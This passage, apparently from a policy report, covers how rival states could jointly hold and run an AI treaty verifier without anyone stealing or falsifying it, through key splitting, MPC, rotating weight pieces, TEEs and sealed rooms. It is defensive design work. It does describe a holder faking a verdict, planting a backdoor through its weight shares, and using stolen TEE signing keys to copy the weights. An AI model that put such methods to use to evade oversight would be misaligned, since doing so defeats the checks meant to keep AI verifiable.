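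| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

Going from three holders to seven divides the independent risk by more than a thousand but cuts the total risk by less than half. Adding more holders cannot bring the total below 1% while they all use the faulty device. A bad software update could also lock everyone out by disabling all the devices at once.

Some connections between holders are weaker. Suppose two of three holders are allies, and a thief who gets one ally's share has a 50% chance of getting the other's. If each share still has a 5% overall chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets the weights under a 2-of-3 rule is about 2.8%, nearly four times what it would be if the holders were independent.

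Nobody can measure these probabilities well, since the events are rare and each group of holders is different. Instead, the parties can simply list every government, company and program that the holders have in common and count how many shares each could reach. In a 3-of-5 scheme, anything that reaches three shares could make theft possible, and losing those three would lock everyone out.

### Checking state-appointed holders

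Software can stop one person from approving twice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a scheme that counts each registered person only once when deciding whether a halted AI agent may resume. In tests that required two people to approve, all 2,000 attempts with a single captured key failed. But the list of registered people doesn't show whether two of them answer to the same employer, so someone has to investigate that.

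| Connection | How it could expose several shares | What an inspector could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance | Allied states agree to pool their shares | Defence and intelligence agreements between the holders' states |
| Employer | One manager gives orders to several holders | Who pays, appoints and can dismiss each holder, and who may act for whom |
| Legal jurisdiction | One court orders several holders to hand over shares | Every state with legal power over each holder, its parent company and its storage site |
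| Hardware supplier | One maker builds the same weakness into several devices | Makers and batch numbers, with randomly chosen devices taken apart |
| Software | One fault or false display misleads several holders | The origin of each program and its components, including shared libraries |
| Cloud provider | One company can copy several shares or cut off access | A drill in which each provider's service is off in turn |
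| Common procedure | Everyone skips the same check | A practice request with a deliberate error, to see who rejects it |
| Coercion | One government threatens several officials or their families | Where the officials and their families live, private interviews, and a drill of a secret distress signal |

An inspector can check whether key holders share an employer, supplier or cloud provider by asking to see contracts and invoices. Alliances and coercion are much harder to check, because a secret agreement or a threat may leave no record, and an election can change a country's alliances. The parties should recount the independent holders every year and whenever a holder's supplier or government changes. If they can't tell whether two holders are independent, it is safer to count them as one.

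Dividing a neutral body's share among five neutral states, as described earlier, cut State A's chance of getting that share to about 0.1%. If a company in A made the devices for three of those states, that estimate would be of little use.

Using different devices and programs gives the parties more products to examine and raises the chance that at least one has a fault. But a fault in one product then exposes one share instead of three, which usually justifies the extra work and risk.

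LayerZero took this approach after the KelpDAO theft. It began developing a second version of its confirmation program in another programming language. For its own approvals, each signer now computes the hash of a request on their own machine. Signers also write their own checking programs and keep the criteria secret from the company and each other. A verifier's holders could also each hash the session request, which would specify the weights to open and the machine to receive the shares, and compare hashes in person before releasing any shares.

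### Requiring shares from different groups

The parties could also limit how many shares from one source count toward approval. LayerZero already allows a similar rule, in which an application names some confirmation services that must all approve and a second list from which a set number must approve. LayerZero is changing its defaults to require five out of five services where possible, and never fewer than three out of three. This makes a false confirmation much harder, but it also lets any one service stop a transaction. In a verifier treaty, requiring every key holder to approve would give each rival a veto over its own inspection.

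A better rule would require shares from any two of three groups. Suppose A, B and a neutral body each appoint three holders, and opening the weights takes two shares from each of two groups. The dealer first makes one share per group under a 2-of-3 rule. In the earlier example, the key was 7 and the shares were 10, 2 and 5. The dealer then splits A's share of 10 among A's three officials using a new line, 10 + 4x modulo 11, which gives them 3, 7 and 0. Any two of them can recover the 10, but even all three together learn nothing about the key, because they have only one group share.

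The table compares this with ordinary rules for the same nine holders. A controls its own three shares and has a 5% chance of obtaining each of the other six. The last column assumes that A refuses to take part and that each of the other six holders has a 5% chance of losing its share.

| Shares needed | A gets enough to steal the weights | The others can't open the weights without A |
| --- | --- | --- |
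| Any 4 of 9 | 26% | 0.2% |
| Any 5 of 9 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Any 6 of 9 | 0.2% | 26% |
| Two from each of two groups | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The group rule does better than "any 5 of 9" on both counts. Under "any 5 of 9", A can reach five shares by getting one from B's officials and one from a neutral. Those two shares are useless to A under the group rule, because it needs two from the same group.

Group rules protect against concentrated ownership by limiting how much one owner's shares count, but they don't help when every group uses the same software. If one fault has a 1% chance of exposing all nine shares, A's chance under the group rule rises from 1.4% to 2.4%. If one program shows all nine holders the same false request, every group may approve it.

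Each of the three groups could use a program written by different people, so that a fault in one would expose only that group's shares. The programs would still have to follow the same written description of a valid request, and a mistake in that description could cause the same error in all of them.

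## Running the model while its weights stay divided

A split key stops protecting the weights once a machine decrypts them to run the model. The parties could instead divide the weights and compute each verdict together, so that no machine ever has the whole model.

### Giving each holder some of the layers

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers, called activations, into another. In model splitting, State A's machine might run the first 30 layers of a verifier, a neutral body's machine the next 30, and State B's machine the last 30. The machines send each other only activations, so the method takes few more resources than running the model normally.

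A holder that wanted the whole model would have to rebuild the layers it lacked. To measure how much retraining this would take, Martic and colleagues trained a network, reset one part of it (usually a single layer) to random values, and retrained the network until its performance returned. They assumed that the holder had everything else, including all the training data.

Two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully. The number of weights in the missing part made little difference. Agents trained to play video games were harder to restore, because an agent with a missing layer could no longer play well enough to produce useful training experience. Giving the thief a stored record of the original agent's play made restoring it much easier.

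The 40% figure probably overstates the protection. Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and thought much faster ones probably existed. They also noted that a thief might have recorded activations. B, for example, could submit its own texts, record the activations that the other holders' machines sent back, and train replacement layers to reproduce them. However, a thief who lacked 60 of 90 layers would have more to rebuild than Martic and colleagues did.

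ResNet50 also regained most of its performance much faster than AlexNet did, probably because its skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, make what the network has learned less concentrated in any one place. Today's language models have skip connections too. Dividing every layer among the holders, instead of giving each one whole layers, would probably protect the model even less, because networks often work well with scattered pieces missing.

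Having to spend 40% of the training cost to rebuild the layers might deter a company, but it is less likely to deter the United States or China, which already train models of this kind. The rebuilt layers would not exactly match the originals, so the thief's copy might make different mistakes. The copy would therefore be more useful for its general abilities than for rehearsing an inspection.

Splitting by layers also leaves the submissions exposed. The holder of the first layers can read each state's logs, and the later holders could probably work out some of the text from the activations. The holder of the last layers produces the verdict and could falsify it.

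### Pieces that stop fitting together

A thief could collect the pieces of the weights by breaking into one holder this year and another the next. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the pieces so often that those stolen at different times don't fit together. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops ways for separate participants to train and run a model together.

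The method relies on changes to the holders' pieces that cancel out. Suppose one holder's piece multiplies its input by 6 and the next holder's multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The holders pick a random number, 2. The first holder doubles its 6 to 12 and the second halves its 5 to 2.5, so the product is still 30. Thirty seconds later they pick 3, and the pieces become 36 and 5/6. A thief who combines the old 12 with the new 5/6 gets 10 instead of 30.

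The real system uses a random reversible matrix, a large grid of numbers, instead of a random number. One holder multiplies its weights by the matrix, its neighbour multiplies by the inverse, and both then delete the matrix and its inverse. To join pieces stolen at different times, a thief would need the combined effect of all the changes in between. Because of the skip connections, each piece of a language model has to match the pieces on both sides, so the thief has to collect every piece within three consecutive steps, or about 90 seconds.

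Long and colleagues designed this for a large pool of participants, most of them honest. They assume an attacker who controls a small fraction of the machines and keeps leaving and rejoining under new names to collect more pieces. If the model had ten pieces, three machines ran each piece, and the pieces changed every 30 seconds, then by their formula an attacker with 1% of the machines would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of collecting a full set in a year. If the pieces never changed, the attacker would almost certainly succeed.

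A verifier would have only a few holders, and each would keep its piece permanently. If all of them colluded at any one moment, they could combine their pieces into the whole model. With two holders, the changes to the pieces don't protect the verifier from either one, because A could save its own piece at the moment it stole B's, and the two would match. With three holders, the changes would help, much as refreshing key shares does, because A would have to steal both of the other pieces at nearly the same time.

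Long and colleagues also tested whether a thief could repair pieces that didn't fit together. They made mismatched changes to every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it seems to be choosing among, was then above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch.

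That falls short of the aim in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), which was to make extracting a usable model cost more than training a new one. Long and colleagues argue that most participants couldn't afford even 10% of the training cost, but a great power could.

A verifier would also be open to an attack that they consider impractical in their own setting. If the same input goes through the model twice, a thief who sees the activations both times can calculate the change between them. A verifier would repeat its input because every session would start with the same agreed prompt. For the model in their tests, a prompt of about 2,000 tokens might be enough. The random opening passage suggested earlier as a defence against rehearsal would probably prevent this attack too.

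The method adds little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, the billion-weight model ran 3% slower, sent 0.1% more data between machines, and used 10% more memory on its graphics chip. After 10,000 changes its perplexity had moved by less than 0.01. At lower precision, rounding errors eventually ruined the model unless the holders kept a more precise copy on disk and applied each change to that. Long and colleagues simulated all the holders on one machine, so they did not test delays between real sites.

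They also trained small models in this divided form. Training took only 1.6% longer than usual, and the models worked just as well. A's developer would never have the finished weights under this method, which could solve a problem that most other arrangements leave open. Each state could still use the agreed data and code to train a similar model by itself.

The drawback is that a piece no longer matches its signed hash after the first change, so an inspector could no longer use the hash to show that the piece was unaltered. To avoid this, the parties could change the pieces only between sessions, then rerun their test questions and sign new hashes. But a thief would then have a whole session to reach every holder.

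### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Multiparty computation (MPC) splits every number into random-looking shares, one per holder, that add up to the real value. To add two hidden numbers, each holder only has to add its own shares. Multiplying them requires a technique that the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991.

In a simple example, the weight is 6 and the input is 7. The holders keep only the last two digits of every result so that the numbers stay small. Before the session, they also receive shares of two random numbers, here 52 and 31, and of their product, 1,612, which is shortened to 12. Neither holder knows any of these numbers in full.

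| Hidden number | Holder 1's share | Holder 2's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, 6 | 81 | 25 |
| Input, 7 | 38 | 69 |
| First random number, 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Second random number, 31 | 75 | 56 |
| Product of the random numbers, 12 | 90 | 22 |

Each holder subtracts its share of 52 from its share of the weight and announces the result. Holder 1 announces 61 and Holder 2 announces 93, which add up to 54 when only the last two digits are kept. They do the same with their shares of 31 and the input, and get 76. Nobody can work out the weight or the input from these totals, because nobody knows the random numbers that were subtracted.

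Holder 1 then calculates 90 + 54 × 75 + 20 × 76 + 54 × 76 = 9,764 and keeps the last two digits, 64. Holder 2 calculates 22 + 54 × 56 + 32 × 76 = 5,478 and keeps 78. Their new shares add up to 142, and the last two digits are 42, the product of 6 and 7. The method works because, in the last two digits, the weight equals 54 + 52 and the input equals 76 + 31, and the two calculations together include every term of (54 + 52) × (76 + 31) when it is multiplied out.

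The holders need new random numbers for every multiplication. If they used the same ones twice, the announced totals would reveal the difference between the two secrets.

*LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) applies the method to whole matrices. This takes about three times as many multiplications as an ordinary calculation, plus a round of messages. The paper also stores each number in 64 bits, so each holder's share of a trillion-weight verifier would fill 8 terabytes. A holder would need 100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 13 to run the whole model normally.

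### Why simple steps become slow

Between its multiplications, a model applies functions that addition and multiplication can't reproduce exactly. A common one, GeLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. An ordinary computer can check whether a number is positive, but a holder whose share is 81 can't, because the hidden number could be anything.

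*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a system from the Chinese company Ant Group, replaces GeLU with simpler formulas. The output is zero for inputs below −4 and equals the input above 3, and two polynomials cover the range in between. The holders run hidden comparisons that give them shares of a 1 for the formula that applies and a 0 for each of the others. They evaluate every formula, multiply each result by its hidden 1 or 0, and add the products, so no holder learns which formula applied.

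Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, is harder still because the holders have to find the largest score, calculate exponentials and divide. Dong and colleagues approximate each exponential by dividing the exponent by 32, adding 1 and squaring the result five times.

All these steps require messages back and forth, and distance makes each round slower. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between servers in Southern California and Seattle. At that rate, the delay alone would add up to almost 35 seconds over a thousand rounds, and it would be longer between holders in Washington and Beijing.

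Better methods have made these steps faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) gives the holders one-time keys in advance, which let them do many comparisons with fewer messages. On BERT-base, a small language model, these functions and related rounding steps took 56% of the running time in the best earlier system of this type. FuseFSS cut that to 42%, so ordinary multiplication and the remaining steps now take more than half.

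### Holders who cheat

Cryptographers call a holder semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn other people's secrets from what it sees. A malicious holder may also send false numbers. PUMA protects against one semi-honest holder out of three, and FuseFSS against one out of two. The methods that Tang and colleagues tested also assume semi-honest holders. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security for AI services, that cryptographic methods for running models assume a semi-honest provider.

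Rival states would have strong reasons to cheat. In the multiplication above, Holder 1 could change the answer to 43 by adding 1 to its final share, and Holder 2 wouldn't notice. If A were a holder, it could clear itself without knowing any of the weights, by waiting until the last step and adding a large number to its share of the score for "within the limit".

A could also alter the weights without seeing them. If the parties had built the verifier by retraining a public model, A could train a backdoor into its own copy of that model, work out how much each weight had changed, and add those differences to its shares. The backdoor might well still work in the verifier despite the retraining. The parties could guard against this by hashing each holder's shares at the start and checking the shares against those hashes before every session, but this works only if the holder then loads the same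 shares that were checked.

The usual defence against false numbers is to give each hidden number a tag, which is a second hidden number equal to the first multiplied by a secret that no holder knows. A holder who adds 1 to its share would also have to add the secret to the tag, which it can't do without knowing the secret. The other holders find the mismatch before anyone sees the verdict. Ma and colleagues mention SHARK, a 2025 system designed to withstand active cheating, and say that stronger protection is an important next step for their own system. A verifier would need that protection from the start. Even then, tags usually show that somebody cheated but not who, so A could still spoil a session.

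### Speeds, and the cost of one verdict

In 2023, PUMA became the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under MPC, according to Dong and colleagues. It took about five minutes per token. The FuseFSS times below are for one pass over a short input.

| System | Model | Holders computing | What the time covers | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | 3 | One token of output | About 5 minutes |
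| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B | 2 | 16 tokens of input | 5.6 seconds |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B | 2 | 64 tokens of input | 8.9 seconds |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2 | 64 tokens of input | 10.6 seconds |

The comparison favors FuseFSS, which by default hides only the input and treats the weights as public. Hiding the weights too would slow the multiplications. Ma and colleagues gave each holder a fast workstation graphics card. BERT-base took 1.1 seconds in their test, and they estimated that it would take 9.9 seconds on a network with less capacity and a delay of 4 milliseconds per round.

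Other recent gains are smaller. By breaking large matrices into smaller ones, Tang and colleagues made MPC up to 33% faster with three holders, and up to 25% faster with a method that works for any number of holders. Most MPC systems for neural networks support at most four holders, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning with Packed Secret Sharing*. Their system supports more, and runs up to 1.8 times as fast as an earlier one of its kind. It does this by packing several numbers into each share, which lowers the number of colluding holders it can withstand. They tested it on image networks, not language models, and assumed semi-honest holders.

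A verdict with a page or two of reasons might be 1,000 tokens long. The model produces them one at a time, so the holders would need about 1,000 passes. The estimates below assume that each pass in FuseFSS uses as many resources as its 16-token test. The last column is an extrapolation that multiplies the figures by 143, the ratio between the two models' sizes.

| | 7 billion weights | A trillion weights (extrapolated) |
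| --- | --- | --- |
| Time at PUMA's speed | 3.5 days | 1.4 years |
| Time at FuseFSS's speed | 1.5 hours | 9 days |
| One-time keys for FuseFSS | 69 terabytes | 10 petabytes |

The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. The work of computing functions such as GeLU grows more slowly than the number of weights, so a large model might need fewer resources than the table suggests. But hiding the weights, working over long distances and protecting against cheating would all require more. Models that normally use only some of their weights for each token would also lose that saving, because the simplest way for the holders to hide which weights a token needs is to use all of them.

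A nine-day wait would be tolerable for a service that gives eight verdicts a year. The keys are a bigger obstacle, because sending 10 petabytes of them over a 10-gigabit connection would take about three months, as long as the gap between checks. Someone also has to make the keys. Ma and colleagues assume an honest dealer does this, but a dealer working with one holder could uncover the hidden numbers.

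The model could take longer to read the logs than to write its verdict. In the FuseFSS tests with LLaMA-7B, increasing the input from 32 to 64 tokens added about 0.075 seconds per extra token. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of logs would take about two hours with 7 billion weights and, scaled in proportion, 12 days with a trillion. The true figures would be higher, because a language model compares each token with the others, so the work grows faster than the length of the text.

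Homomorphic encryption lets one machine calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. Several holders could share the decryption key, and only the machine's operator would have to do the heavy computing. In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that a multiplication done this way takes more than 1,000 times the computing resources of an ordinary one, compared with more than 24 times for MPC. Ma and colleagues also ran BOLT, which combines the two methods, and it took five to six minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT on ordinary processors. A thousand such passes would take at least 3.4 days, about as long as PUMA would need for 1,000 tokens from a far larger model. Holders who can jointly decrypt the verdict can also decrypt the weights, so collusion remains a danger.

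### What the parties gain and risk

How well each method works depends on whom the parties fear most.

| | Fixed layers | Changing layers | MPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a thief needs | Every holder's layers, or enough computing to rebuild the missing ones | Every holder's layers at nearly the same time, or enough computing to repair them | Every share, or any two holders' shares in PUMA |
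| Who can read the logs | The holder of the first layers, and perhaps others | The same | No holder acting alone |
| Can one holder fake a verdict unnoticed? | Yes, unless others rerun its layers | Yes, unless others rerun its layers | Yes, unless the system checks for cheating |
| Can one holder stop the verifier? | Yes, unless another holder has the same layers | Yes, unless another holder has the same layers | Usually |

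MPC gives the best protection against theft by a single holder. It also prevents private rehearsal on the official model, because A can't submit a draft of its logs unless the other holders take part. They can count the queries even though they can't read them. This protection is much weaker if A's developer trained the model and kept a copy. B can't introduce MPC by itself. Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider unless the provider cooperated.

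Hidden inputs would also make it easier to catch A falsifying only the verdicts on its own logs. The other holders could mix A's real submission with test cases and shuffle them before the session. A then couldn't tell which verdict to change. If it changed one at random, the parties might notice a wrong answer to a test case.

The main weakness is that any holder the calculation needs can block access to the model by refusing to take part. In PUMA, each of the three holders has two of the three parts of every number, so any two holders have all the parts between them. They could restart with a replacement if the third walked out, but they could also put the weights together without the third at any time.

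The parties could instead give each piece to several holders. If a model runs across enough machines, no one can unilaterally halt it, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". A state that feared being cut off would welcome that, but the parties would find it harder to shut down a verifier that had started giving bad verdicts. Each extra holder would also give thieves another place to steal a piece from.

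For now, MPC suits a small verifier trained to read data-centre logs and answer in one word. GPT-Neo, an older language model with 1.3 billion weights, took 5.1 seconds to process 128 tokens with FuseFSS, and a one-word verdict needs little more than a single pass over the logs. If a treaty needs a much larger model, the parties would probably have to use sealed hardware, which is far faster but requires them to trust the chip's maker.

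## Running the model inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a chip that hides the code and data inside it from everyone, including the machine's owner. If the weights are readable only inside the TEE, a custodian can run the verifier without being able to copy it. The model also runs at close to its normal speed, which no MPC system can match. But the parties have to trust the company that made the chip and keep determined attackers away from the machine.

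### A session from start to erasure

Suppose State A's national laboratory keeps the machine, and several holders have shares of the key that decrypts the weights. A quarterly check could go as follows.

1. **Start.** A technician switches on the machine. The chip checks the maker's signature on its basic software, sets up the protected area and loads the program that will run the verifier.
2. **Measurement.** The chip computes a hash of that program.
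3. **Attestation.** A and B each send a random number that nobody has used before, called a nonce. The chip signs the hash and the nonce with a private key that the maker built into it. The signed statement also includes a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
4. **Checking.** Officials from each state check that the signature traces back to the maker, that the nonce is the one they sent, and that the hash matches the program both states approved.
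5. **Key release.** Enough holders to meet the threshold encrypt their shares with the new public key. The laboratory passes the shares on but can't read them. Inside the TEE, the program rebuilds the decryption key, opens the weights and checks their hash.
6. **Inference.** A and B send in their encrypted logs, and the model judges them.
7. **Output.** The program releases only the agreed verdict, with a signed statement of how the model produced it.
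8. **Erasure.** The program deletes the keys, and the staff cut the power to clear the memory.

The nonce stops the laboratory from reusing an old statement. Without it, A's staff could save the chip's statement from March, load a different program in June and send B the March statement again.

On an ordinary computer, anyone who can run a model can also copy it. A TEE lets the laboratory run the model without being able to copy it, because the holders give the key to one approved program rather than to the laboratory. That program has no command for exporting the weights. If A's staff added one, the program's hash would change and the holders would withhold their shares of the key. An altered model would also fail the hash check. A's staff could still store the encrypted file and switch the machine on and off.

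The program can also cap the number of queries, but A's staff could reset the counter by restarting the machine from an earlier saved state. The holders can prevent this by releasing the key separately for each session, so that a restarted machine has no key. A then can't test drafts of its own logs unless enough holders agree to a session.

Today's graphics chips leave a gap in this protection. Shumailov and colleagues point out that, unlike protected processors, Nvidia's H100 and H200 do not keep their memory confidential. They also have no built-in way to guarantee that nothing remains after a session, so the operator has to isolate them and cut their power between uses. A trillion-weight verifier running on 13 of these chips would sit unencrypted in their memory until the session ended.

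### A working prototype

In September 2026, Duddu and He published *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which describes what they call the first working version of such a system. They built on the idea that Shumailov and colleagues had described.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can stop the machine's owner from reading private data, but the model may still repeat the data in its answers. Duddu and He ran three open models in a TEE and asked questions designed to extract sensitive details from a private document. Without further protection, two of the models disclosed details every time, and the third did so more than half the time.

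They then retrained each model to withhold sensitive details even when they disturbed its internal values in the ways most likely to cause a leak. They also had a separate model check every answer and rewrite any that revealed those details. With both defences in place, the same attacks succeeded between 1% and 3% of the time.

The program also generates the same number of tokens for every answer and then removes the padding. Longer answers take longer to produce, so without padding, someone timing the machine could learn something about the contents. In a treaty verifier, padding would stop laboratory staff from using the response time to guess the verdict.

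Duddu and He ran models with 7 to 9 billion weights on one server with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. These are the results for questions about a private document.

| Step or effect | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Hashing the model once, at the start | 58–65 seconds |
| Answering one question | 1.9–3.2 seconds |
| Checking the answer for leaks | 8.6 seconds |
| Rewriting an answer that leaks | 29.4 seconds |
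| Extra time for signed statements | About 0.1% |
| Accuracy lost on general knowledge and reasoning tests | 0.6–5.3 percentage points |

Running a model inside a TEE adds less than 7% to its running time, according to earlier benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. If their models used two bytes per weight, as is common, hashing a one-terabyte verifier at the same speed would take about an hour. Both delays would be minor for a service that gives eight verdicts a year.

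The signed statements link the model, the prompt, the input and the output. B can therefore confirm that the agreed weights produced the verdict, which it couldn't do with only a hash of the stored file. Each statement contains only a hash of A's logs, so B doesn't have to see the logs themselves. If inspectors later obtained A's original records, they could use that hash to check whether the records match the logs A submitted.

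The real leak rates are probably higher than reported. An automatic tool labeled the sensitive details, and Duddu and He acknowledge that their tests ignored anything it missed. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to remove paraphrased secrets and to check whether any remained, so it may have missed the same ones both times. A simpler search for the exact wording gave similar results, but it couldn't detect paraphrases.

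A verifier would need these defences if it gave reasons for its answers, but few of them if it answered in one word. A second model that rewrote those reasons might change the meaning of an accusation, so the parties would have to test the two models together.

In another test, the model searched a private database, and an observer who saw which records it opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. Duddu and He cut this to 5% by having the model read every record in a fixed order. That takes longer as the database grows, and they consider it impractical above 100,000 records. A quarter's logs from a large data centre could easily exceed that, so the verifier might have to work from summaries.

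The prototype rests on two assumptions that suit businesses better than rival states. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's maker. They also exclude side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from clues such as timing or power use, and expect operators to install existing defences against them.

### Who made the chip, and who can touch it

B's trust in a signed statement depends on a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's maker. In Duddu and He's prototype, the chains lead to Intel and Nvidia. Both are American, as is AMD, another large supplier of server chips with TEEs. If the US government obtained a maker's signing key, or ordered the company to use it, the government could certify an ordinary computer as a genuine TEE. The holders' checks would all pass, and they would send their shares to a machine that could copy everything.

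The prototype also relies on an Nvidia service to check the graphics chip. A treaty should let each party check the chip's certificates on its own computers. Otherwise Nvidia could stop a session by switching off the service, or its government could order it to.

Using Chinese chips would only reverse the problem. The parties could run the verifier on one American and one Chinese TEE and compare the verdicts. That would make a false verdict harder to arrange, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because a thief would only have to break one of the two TEEs.

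B can't settle the question by examining the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes how an inspector could in principle photograph each layer with a scanning microscope, removing one layer to reach the next, but this destroys the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so B could take dozens apart, find nothing wrong and still install one with a backdoor.

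The custodian's physical control of the machine is just as serious a problem. Cloud companies use TEEs mainly to reassure customers that other software on the server and remote administrators can't read their data. A's laboratory would have the machine in its own building for years, with skilled engineers and good equipment. Nvidia does not claim that the TEE in its Hopper chips, which include the H100, can withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

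### What a few hundred dollars can expose

In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat leading TEEs. A team from Belgium and Britain published *Battering RAM*. A group centred on Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States published *WireTap* and, a few weeks later, *TEE.fail*.

| Attack | Access and budget | What it exposed |
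| --- | --- | --- |
| *Battering RAM* | Physical access, about $50 of parts | Readable data from an Intel TEE; false attestation on AMD servers |
| *WireTap* | Physical access, under $1,000 | The signing key of an older type of Intel TEE |
| *TEE.fail* | Physical access, under $1,000 | Signing keys from newer Intel servers, which also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips |

The stolen signing keys are the most worrying result for a shared verifier. A's laboratory could use one to pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine TEE, receive the key shares and copy the weights. To B, it would look like a normal session. The maker can revoke a signing key once it learns of the theft, but by then A would have the weights.

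Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physically securing the servers reduces the risk. These answers are reasonable for a cloud customer, who can usually rely on the cloud company to guard its building, but they are little help to B, which wants a TEE because it doesn't trust the people who control the building.

### China's questions about the H20

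Suspicion of chip makers has already caused a dispute between the United States and China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking features in exported chips and asked Nvidia for documents about possible backdoors.

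Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post a few days later, it added that the chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any.

The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor, but Nvidia had no practical way to prove that there wasn't one. The H20 was an ordinary commercial product, and China would have stronger reasons to suspect an American chip that protected a treaty's verifier. American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Huawei chip in that role.

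### Sealing the room instead of the chip

The parties could rely less on the chip by controlling everything that enters or leaves the room around it. A chip with a backdoor is much less dangerous if it can't send anything out.

This is the idea behind Cankaya's isolated room, part of a design sometimes called the "Glass Perimeter". Each side checks the result there on its own computers, because Cankaya doubts that rivals would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. An optical link can be made one-way by leaving the sensor out of the sending end and the light source out of the receiving end. Either side can also remove an optical part at short notice and take it to a laboratory, which is practical because these parts are much simpler than chips.

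B may still have to use fast chips that it doesn't trust, such as American ones if B is China. Cankaya proposes pairing each fast chip with a small, simple device that B builds itself. The device gives the chip the model's input but withholds the answer from A's machine, so a rigged chip can't copy it. The chip does the heavy calculation, and the device compares the two answers. But if A's machine and B's chip had the same backdoor, the same hidden signal in the logs could make both give the same false verdict.

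The weights also have to stay in the room. Once the holders release the key, every machine that runs the verifier, including B's, may contain readable weights. No computer, drive or broken part should leave the room intact. If the parties want to send a backup out, the machines could encrypt it with one key from A and another from B, so that neither party could open it alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests this kind of double encryption for models awaiting a compliance check.

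Seals, locked cases and sensors can also protect the equipment, either by making it hard to alter (tamper resistance) or by making alterations hard to hide (tamper evidence). A broken seal is useful when someone has modified the machine, because the parties can reject its verdict and replace it. It is much less useful against theft, because the thief may have copied the weights before anyone notices. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state, so he would add cameras, sensors or guards for as long as the equipment is in use.

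The sensors must not leak data themselves. Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from an AI chip even when its TEE is working. The parties could limit their own sensors to rough averages, but A supplies the electricity and could take finer readings outside the room. Running each session on batteries inside the room would make this harder.

The sealed machines could also answer a random challenge from B every few seconds. This would limit the time available for tampering, as long as nobody had copied the machines' signing keys. But AI chips fail often, so a missed answer isn't good evidence of an attack unless other sensors also show something unusual.

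The parties can use sealed chips and a sealed room together. If they put TEEs inside a jointly guarded room, someone with $1,000 of equipment would have to attach it without B's guards or cameras noticing, and a maker with a backdoor would need a way to get the data out. A could still overpower the guards if the room were on its territory, so the machines would also need the automatic memory wipe described earlier.

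### How much to enclose

The parties could seal a single chip, a whole building or something in between.

| What they seal | Advantage for a verifier | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chip | Very little to guard | Too small for a large model |
| A pod (dozens to hundreds of chips that work together) | Can hold the whole model and its spare chips | Repairs need inspectors from both sides |
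| A shipping container with one or more pods | Both sides can inspect it before it moves to its site | Repairs may mean taking it back to the inspection site |
| A data centre | Space for guards, tests and repairs | More doors, cables and staff to watch |

A small pod in its own locked room is probably the best fit for a trillion-weight verifier. Nvidia already sells a single rack with 72 AI chips, far more than the 13 the model needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests keeping a pod at least a few feet from other equipment, which makes it harder for a neighbouring machine to pick up signals.

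A container would suit a neutral site. Both rivals could inspect it together, seal it and watch it travel. If contact with the container failed for longer than an agreed time, the treaty could require a new inspection before anyone used it again.

### Cost and readiness

Cankaya's target is for his system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That target applies to whole data centres, and a verifier's room would be much smaller. He suggests at least three sets of computers, one for each rival and one for a third party. Three sets would take 39 chips if each ran the trillion-weight model. Guards and inspectors might well cost more than the chips.

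Cankaya also wants a system that the parties could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that engineers might develop and install separate monitoring devices after several months of focused work, while new security features inside AI chips would take several years to reach enough machines. The paper also estimates that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.

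In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect that states could evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. The remaining work includes building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure and designing tamper-proof cases for servers.

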